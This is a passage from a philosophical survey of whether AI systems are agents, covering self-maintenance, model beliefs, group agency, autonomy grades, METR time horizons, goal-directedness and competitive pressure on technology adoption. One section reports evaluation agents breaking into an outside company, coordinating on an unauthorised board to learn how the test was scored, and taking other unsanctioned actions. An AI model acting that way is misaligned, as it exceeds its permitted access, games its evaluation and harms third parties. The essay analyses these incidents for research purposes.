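- Interactional asymmetry: the agent is the source of what passes between it and its surroundings. The bacterium swims to the sugar, whereas a hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed hasn't acted, even if it does him good.

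They think people meet these conditions through their habits and sense of who they are, as well as their bodies. For example, a philosopher struggles to finish a paper partly because she thinks of herself as a philosopher.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models fail the first condition because people build and maintain them, and nothing a model writes keeps it in existence. They fail the second because their standards of success come from a training objective that developers chose. A chatbot only responds to prompts, but an AI agent with memory and tools meets the third condition to some extent, because it can write plans that direct its later steps. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is a "library-that-talks", which is close to the cultural-technology view.

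Some of their evidence is out of date. They say that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but recent models often correct themselves partway through a chain of thought, and a coding agent can run tests and try again when they fail. Their main point still holds, because the agent loses nothing if the tests keep failing.

But it's not obvious why agency should depend on self-maintenance. A woman on a ventilator needs machines and nurses to stay alive, and she can still decide to change her will. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that her cells still maintain themselves, which is true but seems to have little to do with her decision. A program that earned money online, rented its own servers and copied itself elsewhere when it couldn't pay the bill would come close to meeting all three conditions, yet it might understand no more than Codex does. Self-maintenance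 explains why some things matter to an animal, but it is less convincing as a condition for doing anything at all.

Barandiaran and Almendros also don't support the view that an agent needs a mind. A bacterium presumably has no beliefs, and it would fail Margaryan's requirements of forethought and self-reflection just as a machine would. Barandiaran and Almendros agree with Floridi that something without a mind can be an agent, but they disagree with him about whether it has to be alive.

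### Whether a language model has beliefs and desires

People who accept Davidson's theory can still count AI systems as agents if the systems have the right mental states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide this into two questions: whether a language model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them.

They are fairly confident about representation. One of their main examples is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. In another version of the experiment, the researchers chose one of the four possible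 opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did just as well on those games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

A probe could find information that the model never uses, so the researchers altered the activity that encoded particular squares. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that states like these meet the conditions of most leading theories of representation, because the states carry information about the world, affect the output and arose through training, which is a kind of selection.

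A road atlas represents the world too, and nobody thinks it acts. For dispositions to act, Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a task into parts and change the plan when it fails. It is natural to explain this by a belief about the state of the code and a desire to satisfy the user. But they hesitate, for four reasons:

1. The user sets the agent's goal.
2. Each session starts from nothing, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up.
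3. The agent's tendencies come from its pre-training, its later training and its instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.
4. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the behaviour a great deal.

The first two reasons are not very strong. The first is close to Rehak's point that an AI system's goals come from outside, but so do a conscript's. As for the second, people with severe amnesia forget each day's events but still act for reasons, such as pouring a glass of water because they are thirsty. Some AI agents also keep notes from one session to the next.

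Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, and they suggest two replies. Each session may contain a different agent, much as Chalmers counts each thread separately. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs care, because anyone who can dismiss awkward outputs as lies can defend almost any theory of what a model believes. As a better approach, they propose varying the prompts in a game to see whether the model's strategy stays the same.

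Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make a bolder claim about systems that combine a language model with written records. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town where each character had a file of memories and goals that a language model used to plan its day. One character, whose file said that it wanted to plan a Valentine's Day party, went round the town, invited every resident and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the sentences in the file to be the character's beliefs and desires, and argue that this is correct on nearly all the theories they survey. The exceptions are theories that tie desire to pleasure, or belief to conscious experience.

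The sentence about the party led to a long series of sensible steps towards a party, which a recipe stuck to a fridge would not do by itself. This is a reply to the objection that the sentence was just an instruction from the researchers, and no more a desire than a recipe is. It is harder to say whether the sentence led to those steps in the way that a desire does, because the climber's slip shows that having the right state cause the right result is not enough. Goldstein and Levinstein expect researchers to make progress on this question because they can look inside a model more easily than inside a brain.

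### Companies

Companies are a useful test case because people routinely say a company wants, plans or does something, although it has no single mind. In *Group Agency* (2011), philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups really are agents. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to open a shop in Leeds. They all agree that the company should open it if there is enough demand and enough money, and otherwise not.

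| | Enough demand? | Enough money? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself, because it holds that both conditions are met and that it shouldn't open the shop. To act consistently, it needs a procedure, such as voting on the two conditions and letting the conclusion follow. The company will then open the shop, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit concluded that a group with suitable procedures has beliefs and goals of its own, which can't be inferred from what most of its members think.

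A company also does well on the tests that don't require a mind. Kenton and colleagues use a firm as one of their first examples of an agent, and Floridi and Sanders say that organisations can play the role of moral agents. List compared AI systems with group agents in a 2021 paper.

The company's human members weaken the comparison. The company can't open a shop in Leeds unless people sign a lease and hire the staff, and those people have beliefs and intentions. A follower of Davidson can say that the company acts only because they do. When Codex deletes a folder, there may be no person at that step whose intention could play the same role. So the example shows that an agent's goal needn't be the goal of most of its parts, but it doesn't show that there can be an agent with no minds in it.

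The company could replace its directors and staff one by one with software that makes the same decisions. It would keep trading, and its rivals would predict its prices as before. If its agency came from its members' minds, it would stop being an agent when the last person left, and no customer could notice. That sounds odd, but it may be right. An automated lighthouse looks the same from the sea as it did when it had a keeper, although nobody in it is watching for ships any more.

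List and Pettit would say that the automated company still has beliefs and goals, because it is enough that its states guide what it does in the right way. In that case it isn't mindless. If beliefs require more than that, a follower of Davidson will deny that the company acts. So people can't use even this example to settle whether an agent needs a mind until they agree on what a mind is.

### What is verbal and what is factual

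Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is about words by banning the word in question and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. "Agent" is a good candidate for this test because it has several established meanings. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that computer scientists define it differently from lawyers and economists, for whom an agent is roughly someone who acts on another's behalf. An estate agent is an agent in this sense *because* she serves her client's purposes, whereas Harari's slogan treats serving someone else's purposes as characteristic of a tool. In AI research, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition and calls it "functional agency".

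Without the word "agent", the main tests become three separate questions. The table gives rough answers, and those for the bacterium and the coding agent go beyond the original sources for the tests.

| | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? | Does a goal explain it better than a mechanism? | Does it maintain itself by its own standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only with its designers included | Borderline | No |
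| AlphaGo's network | Only with its training included | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Often, within a session | Probably | No |
| Bacterium | Mostly only with evolution included | Probably | Yes |

The bacterium resembles the thermostat more than one might expect. It would swim towards sugar that contained a poison it couldn't detect, though natural selection might eventually produce bacteria that stayed away.

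Floridi, Barandiaran and Almendros could all accept the whole table. To the extent that they differ only over which column to call "agency", their dispute is verbal. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes giving each system a profile that scores it on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons, rather than classifying it as an agent or not. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency. A profile lets someone say that a coding agent plans well but has little autonomy without first deciding what to call it.

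The table's entries are matters of fact. Researchers can find out how often a coding agent adapts when a familiar command does something new, whether its strategy survives a change of wording, and whether the internal states that seem to represent its goal guide its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate mostly over facts of this kind, which better experiments could settle.

Experiments alone won't settle whether a state that does everything a desire does *is* a desire. The question is about more than the word "desire", because someone who thinks Codex really wants to finish its task may also think that stopping it frustrates a desire. But even without a theory of desire, researchers can test whether Codex's goals persist when nobody is giving it instructions.

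## What current AI systems do on their own

Researchers usually give an AI system a task, see how much it completes without help, and sometimes find that it has also done something nobody asked for. These results are matters of degree, so they suit a graded profile like the one Dung proposes.

### Grading chatbots and coding agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, none of which requires humanlike mental states:

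- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level 2 a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over. At level 4 the system does everything itself in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in the rest.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Limited power over physical objects earns the same grade, 3, as considerable power exercised through people.
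- Goal complexity runs from one simple goal, through many subgoals that the system must balance, to goals that it generates for itself.
- Generality is the range of different tasks it can do.

The first two columns of scores below are theirs. The last column is a rough estimate for a system like Codex that works for hours on a large program.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Coding agent, late 2026 |
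|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Goal complexity | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 | 3 to 4 |

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a coding agent that stops to ask about important decisions has an autonomy of 3, and one that works overnight with wide permissions is closer to 4. Coding agents interpret vague instructions, which is part of level 5 for goal complexity, but they fall short of that level because they don't generate goals without limit. A chatbot built on a 2026 model would score higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity, but its efficacy would still be 2 because somebody has to act on what it writes.

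The efficacy scale covers simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where a system affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a real folder fits none of these, because the folder is neither simulated nor a physical object, and the agent can delete it without a person acting. The score of 3 for Claude with tools therefore looks a little low.

Much of a system's profile depends on its set-up rather than its model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the program around the model a harness. The same model can run in a chat window or in a harness that lets it act. An owner can quickly reduce an agent's efficacy by taking away its tools, which is consistent with the view that AI is a tool. High autonomy doesn't refute that view either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, higher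 than either language model, but the passenger still chooses the destination.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook assesses AI systems on eight dimensions and concludes that they are "neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents". Crook's worked example is a video recommender, but the dimensions apply to chatbots and coding agents too. Both would score high on flexibility and structural coherence, meaning that their parts work together, and very low on embodiment. Both learn within a session but not much beyond it. The coding agent would score much higher on goal-directedness and temporal coherence, because its later steps build on earlier ones. Neither would score high on autonomy, which Crook defines as starting to act without a prompt, though the coding agent needs far fewer prompts once it has started. Reflexivity, the capacity to reflect on one's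 own goals, is the hardest to score, because either system can write a criticism of its own plan, but that may not be reflection in Crook's demanding sense.

Crook's practical worry is that a man who meant to watch one video won't resist a recommender as he would a pushy salesman, because it lacks the cues by which people recognise agents, such as a body and self-propelled movement. Crook admits that the evidence linking the missing cues to weaker resistance is only suggestive. Chatbots probably create the opposite problem, since their fluent conversation encourages people to see more agency than there is. A coding agent that works in the background is more like the recommender.

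### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how its success falls as the tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

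*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 1. Its chance of completing a three-hour task is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent, and its chance with a 48-hour task is 20 per cent. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only three.

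The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can be left running. An agent might take forty minutes to finish a 12-hour task, or run for two days and fail. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only a little over a hundred tasks, all of them in software.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours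 or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

The problem is at the top of the range. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The round adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven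 months. The new figures are second-hand, but they continue a trend METR had already observed.

Defenders of the tool view can accept all this, because the testers wrote the tasks and decided what would count as success, and a tool with greater capacity is still a tool. However, instructions for a week's work can't specify every step, so longer tasks leave more for the system to fill in. Longer tasks also make it more useful to describe the system as a quasi-agent, since nobody could predict from the model's weights what it would do on the third day.

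### Real work and human help

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and resources are seldom short. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

That seems too strong, because AI companies' records of their own work also show progress, though from a much lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore somewhere near two to four hours on OpenAI's own work, whereas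 the report about METR's tests puts it at about a week.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, but much of the roughly tenfold gap is probably real. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap to benchmark design, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

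Agents' success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models produce work "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both findings may be true if a design can be nearly good enough and still not be useful.

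In September OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. People also supply most of the ideas. A Russian news report on OpenAI's November figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that researchers in post-training and safety credited humans with all the main ideas behind the company's recent models, though one researcher in pre-training said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

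This is some of the best evidence for the tool view, because people chose the purposes, judged the results and stepped in when the work went wrong. It is weaker evidence against quasi-agency, because needing help can reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of goals, as it does for an apprentice electrician.

Other figures in the same report fit the tool view less well. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day, and more than two-thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once. People set the agents' tasks, but no one can watch 45 hours of work in a day, so most of the steps must happen unobserved.

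### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

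GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each reading is off by about 10 per cent. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, which showed how accurate it could be, and then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 16.8 and the model's real towers 16.2, the model would have gained 1.2 centimetres over random when its accuracy allowed 1.8. Its goal-directedness would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

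Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then continued without taking more. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answers didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable property of each model.

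Everitt and colleagues tested models from early 2025 in a toy world, with at most five blocks in the main tasks. They left out models that produce long intermediate reasoning, because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. Newer coding agents may well do better.

The result counts against the view that these systems pursue goals relentlessly. On the tool view, the model is a device that performs worse as a whole than its parts would suggest, as a car with a good engine and good tyres may still handle badly. On the quasi-agent view, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a system that quasi-desires both a tall tower and a quick finish would skimp on measuring. Such a system would still have goals, as does a dog that stops herding to eat. Everitt and colleagues allow for this explanation, since they tested only the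 goal in the prompt. Researchers could check it by removing the pressure to be brief and seeing whether the model then measures more.

### Whether models have stable preferences

An agent with purposes of its own should also prefer some outcomes to others without being told which to prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that large language models do. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for one set of values that would explain the choices. If a model prefers a holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to a book, for instance, consistency requires it to prefer the holiday to the book. Larger models were more consistent. Some of the values were ones no developer would have wanted, such as placing more weight on lives in some countries than in others.

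Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a more sceptical conclusion the same year in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examined claims that models hold the values of particular cultures. They found that a model's answers changed with the format of the question, that its position on some issues didn't predict its position on others, and that prompting it to take a culture's point of view had erratic effects.

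These findings are compatible. A diner who doesn't care whether he has soup or salad may still name the first one on the menu every time a waiter makes him choose. His choices would be consistent only because of the menu's order. Similarly, a model's choices can be orderly in one format and change in another. On the tool view, the orderliness comes from patterns in human writing, and the format determines which pattern the model reproduces. A quasi-agent theorist would give little weight to a preference that disappears when the question is reworded, because it predicts too little, but would count one that survives as a real quasi-desire, whatever its origin. Neither paper studied what a coding agent does over hours of work, where preferences would have more practical effect.

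*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a study of the model's internal states. It gives a good reason for studying those states: good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system that pursues some other goal might still be helpful if helpfulness serves that goal.

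### What agents did that nobody assigned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack an outside company, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

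The 700 agents that joined in probably made something closer to a few decisions repeated many times than 700 independent ones, because copies of one model tend to do the same thing when they read the same messages. About 500 other agents didn't join in.

An instrumentalist can call the incident a serious product defect, like a chatbot's flattery, because training that rewards high scores may produce a tendency to look for whatever affects the score. On this account the agents had no purpose of their own, and OpenAI could still pause some of its training afterwards. But the car that pulls to the left is a poor comparison, because it pulls the same way on every road, whereas these agents found a target that nobody had mentioned and kept working towards it. An observer who treated them as quasi-desiring a high score would have had at least some warning that they might look for information about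 the scoring wherever they could get it, unlike an observer who only called them defective.

Even so, the agents' goal came, directly or indirectly, from a test that people had set them. They took an unapproved route to it but did not think of a new goal, as a bored sheepdog does when it herds the neighbour's sheep. A user who sets a goal does not thereby approve every means of reaching it, so taking an unapproved route is enough to make an agent more than a mere tool. These agents were still much less independent than Harari's mercenaries, who wanted the land for themselves.

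Some incidents are better evidence about the test than about the system. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If testers tell a model to break into a practice target but leave a real one within reach, it may breach the real one while following its instructions as it understands them, without having adopted a new goal.

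In 122 test runs with safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 runs, about 8 per cent of the total. Ordinary users should see fewer such actions because their systems have safeguards, but testing without them gives a better idea of what the model itself tends to do. A rate of 8 per cent would be high for an agent that a company runs hundreds of times a day. A tool theorist will compare this to a failure rate, while a quasi-agent theorist will ask whether the 19 actions helped with the assigned tasks, since random faults usually wouldn't.

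*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* warns that evidence of deliberate "AI scheming" remains limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. Researchers could add a control to the Hugging Face case by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and giving half the agents a full account of how the scoring works. If METR is right about the aim, those agents should have little reason to attack anything. If they attack as often as the others, the scoring wasn't the goal, and a tendency to attack whatever is within reach would explain their behaviour better.

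## Whether competition forces people to adopt a technology

Competitive pressure is the disadvantage people face when their rivals adopt a technology and they don't. An owner who is unhappy with an AI agent can take away its tools or switch it off, but doing so may put her at too great a disadvantage if a competitor keeps its own agent running.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe noticed that scholars mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. In 2015 he tried to preserve what was right in the idea with a theory he called military-economic adaptationism, which holds that military and economic competition limits societies to a narrow range of technological paths. A society can experiment with different arrangements, but if it rejects a technology that gives a decisive military or economic advantage, rivals that adopted it will conquer the society, take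 its trade or frighten it into copying them. The arrangements that last are those that compete well, whether or not anyone prefers them.

In the early nineteenth century, some northern Māori tribes in New Zealand bought muskets from European traders and raided neighbours who had few or none. Thousands of people died. The other tribes needed muskets of their own, and to pay for them they grew potatoes and prepared flax for the traders, which left less time for other work. The raiding died down in the 1830s, when most tribes had muskets and none had much of an advantage. A chief who refused muskets on principle could have changed which tribes survived, but probably could not have stopped muskets from spreading.

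Ellul said that technique obeys its own laws, but it was hard to see what enforced them. Dafoe's theory is that competition between rivals enforces them. The technology needs no mind or purpose for this to happen, and the people involved can all be acting sensibly.

Dafoe's main condition is scale. Within one country over a few years, people's tastes and quarrels can do much to shape a technology, as they did with the bicycle. Across many countries over a century or two, he thinks competition tends to override such local choices. He also regards his theory as one case of a broader theory in which the environment always selects among technologies, but not always through war or trade. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. According to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), they lost it because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine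 and wanted to go touring. On this account, the outcome depended on fashion and might have been different if tastes had been different.

The mechanism also requires rivals who can do serious harm, no authority that can restrain them all, and a decisive technology. If we judge whether a technology is decisive by whether countries adopt it, no evidence could count against Dafoe's theory. To test the theory fairly, we have to judge how much of an advantage the technology gives before looking at who adopted it.

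### A game with two firms

Suppose Hill and Moss are the only two law firms in a town, and each is considering software that drafts contracts. If neither adopts it, each makes a profit of 3. If only Hill adopts it, Hill can undercut Moss and take some of its clients, so Hill makes 4 and Moss makes 1. If both adopt it, neither gains clients, but both have cut their fees and must pay for the software, so each makes 2. In the table, Hill's profit comes first.

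| | Moss abstains | Moss adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Hill abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hill adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Hill does better by adopting the software whatever Moss does. If Moss abstains, adopting gives Hill 4 instead of 3, and if Moss adopts, it gives Hill 2 instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to Moss, so both adopt and make 2, though each would have made 3 if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

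If a regulator fines any firm that uses the software an amount *f*, adopting gives Hill 4 − *f* instead of 3 if Moss abstains, and 2 − *f* instead of 1 if Moss adopts. Either way, Hill does better by adopting only if *f* is less than 1. With a fine of 1.5, both firms abstain, so each gets 3 and pays no fine. A fine of 0.5 is too small to change what they do, so both still adopt and each ends up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get without a fine.

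The pressure isn't always harmful. If joint adoption gave each firm 3.5, Hill would still be under pressure, because abstaining alone would leave it with 1, but both firms would be glad of the result. A Victorian dentist who started using anaesthetic to keep up with the dentist next door had little reason to regret it. The payoffs also cover only the two firms. In the original game the clients get cheaper contracts, so the town as a whole may well gain from a change that both firms regret.

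The firms can escape much more easily if adopting alone brings a smaller gain. Suppose the software is unreliable and clients are wary of it, so that a firm that adopts alone makes only 2.5. Hill then does better to abstain if Moss abstains (3 rather than 2.5) and to adopt if Moss adopts (2 rather than 1). The firms can settle into both abstaining or both adopting, depending on what they expect each other to do. A false rumour that Moss had bought the software could lead both to adopt, while a promise to abstain that each believed could keep both out. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found the same pattern in a simple model of a race to build dangerous AI. People often call a situation an arms race without checking which of these games applies.

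### Two centuries of rivalry between states

Helen Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether countries adopt technology faster when competition between them is stronger. New technology usually hurts somebody powerful, who then lobbies the government to block it. In their model, a government weighs this lobbying against the risk of a dispute with another country, which it is more likely to win if it has modern technology. Disputes are more likely when many countries are of similar strength, so the government then has more reason to support the technology. The lobbyists also have less reason to oppose it, since they too would suffer from a defeat.

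The data cover 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, Milner and Solstad measured how fast the number of units per person grew. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country wouldn't seem slow to adopt technology because it sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

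They measured competition by how evenly countries shared the world's power. A country's share, π, is its average share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With *n* countries, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This measure is 0 if all countries have equal shares and 1 if one country has everything. For four countries with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, it would be 0.6. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it would be about 0.26, which on this theory means more competition. The real figure has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

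Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. The model predicts that a fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, will raise annual growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent. Over ten years, use would grow by about 72 per cent instead of about 52 per cent. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

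One of Milner and Solstad's checks bears on whether a technology has to be decisive for competition to drive its adoption. Televisions and cash machines are little help in a war, so if fear of rivals drives adoption, it should affect them less than lorries or power stations. When the researchers left out televisions and cash machines, the effect grew by about 20 per cent.

Their case study is the Swedish railways. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected proposals to fund them. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents said that trains would spread cholera. Private attempts failed too. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the next parliament agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per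 cent of government revenue on building railways. People had known for years that trains could carry troops, so the main change was in how much danger Swedes thought they were in.

This is good evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, but it has limits. The worldwide analysis has only 188 yearly observations, and the distribution of power changes slowly, so other slow changes could explain part of the pattern. When Milner and Solstad allowed for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect fell by about a third. Military spending by neighbours and great powers had a very small effect, which is more puzzling if fear drives adoption. A typical increase in that spending was associated with a rise in annual adoption of at most a few tenths of a percentage point, compared with about 1.3 points for a typical change in concentration.

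The study is also about how fast adoption happens. Use of these technologies grew by more than 4 per cent a year even when competition was only average, presumably because people found them useful. Sweden went without a railway network for decades and survived to build one later. Rivalry seems to speed up adoption, but it is much harder to show that countries couldn't have refused.

### Technologies that people turned down

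Grace collected examples of refusal because she thought people were too quick to call technology unstoppable. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She also says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces against those choices are weaker than most people think.

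She adds that people often fail to pursue valuable technologies even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Demand alone can do surprisingly little to get a technology developed. The case also fits Milner and Solstad's theory fairly well, since mass production of penicillin came during the Second World War, when the American government pushed for it.

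The research group AI Impacts has studied three cases in more detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of the losses from holding back. They are 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century for geoengineering, and 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for nuclear power in the countries that rejected it. For trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, they are 1 to 10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic alone.

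These are large sums, but a technology can be very valuable without giving a country a decisive advantage over its rivals. If one country cooled the planet, its rivals would get the cooler weather too, so a country that refuses doesn't fall behind. A faster vaccine trial would likewise have helped people everywhere. Nuclear power helps the country that has it, but a country that rejects it can burn gas or buy electricity from its neighbours. None of these is much like the musket. They show that people can refuse a very tempting technology, but not that they can do so when refusing would put a rival ahead.

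Weapons provide better tests. *Paths Untaken*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, mentions that Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Historians disagree about how complete the ban was, but guns did become much less important there. Japan faced no powerful enemy for most of that time. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. This is almost exactly what Dafoe would predict.

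Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the view that competition forces states to adopt decisive technologies. Few technologies are more decisive, yet states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counts. Some could do so because they had another source of safety. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which had troops there to defend it. American pressure penalised continuing the programme, and American protection made it less dangerous to stop. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, as the wars near its borders were ending. India and Pakistan, which feared each other, kept theirs. Competition therefore leaves states some room to refuse even a decisive technology, but usually when an ally's protection or the end of a conflict has reduced the threat they face.

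Our picture of the past may also be too pessimistic, because the weapons that countries built are better known than the ones they considered but didn't build. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many still need study. He also warns that when a state rejects a weapon, people tend to assume afterwards that it would never have worked. A defender of Dafoe could make the same mistake by deciding afterwards that a rejected weapon would never have been decisive.

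Even so, the Verfassungsblog essay is cautious about expecting restraint with AI. Restraint has been easier when a technology took many years to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. Generative AI has had paying customers almost from the start, many companies make it, and the public uses it despite being uneasy about it.

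### Handing over tasks one at a time

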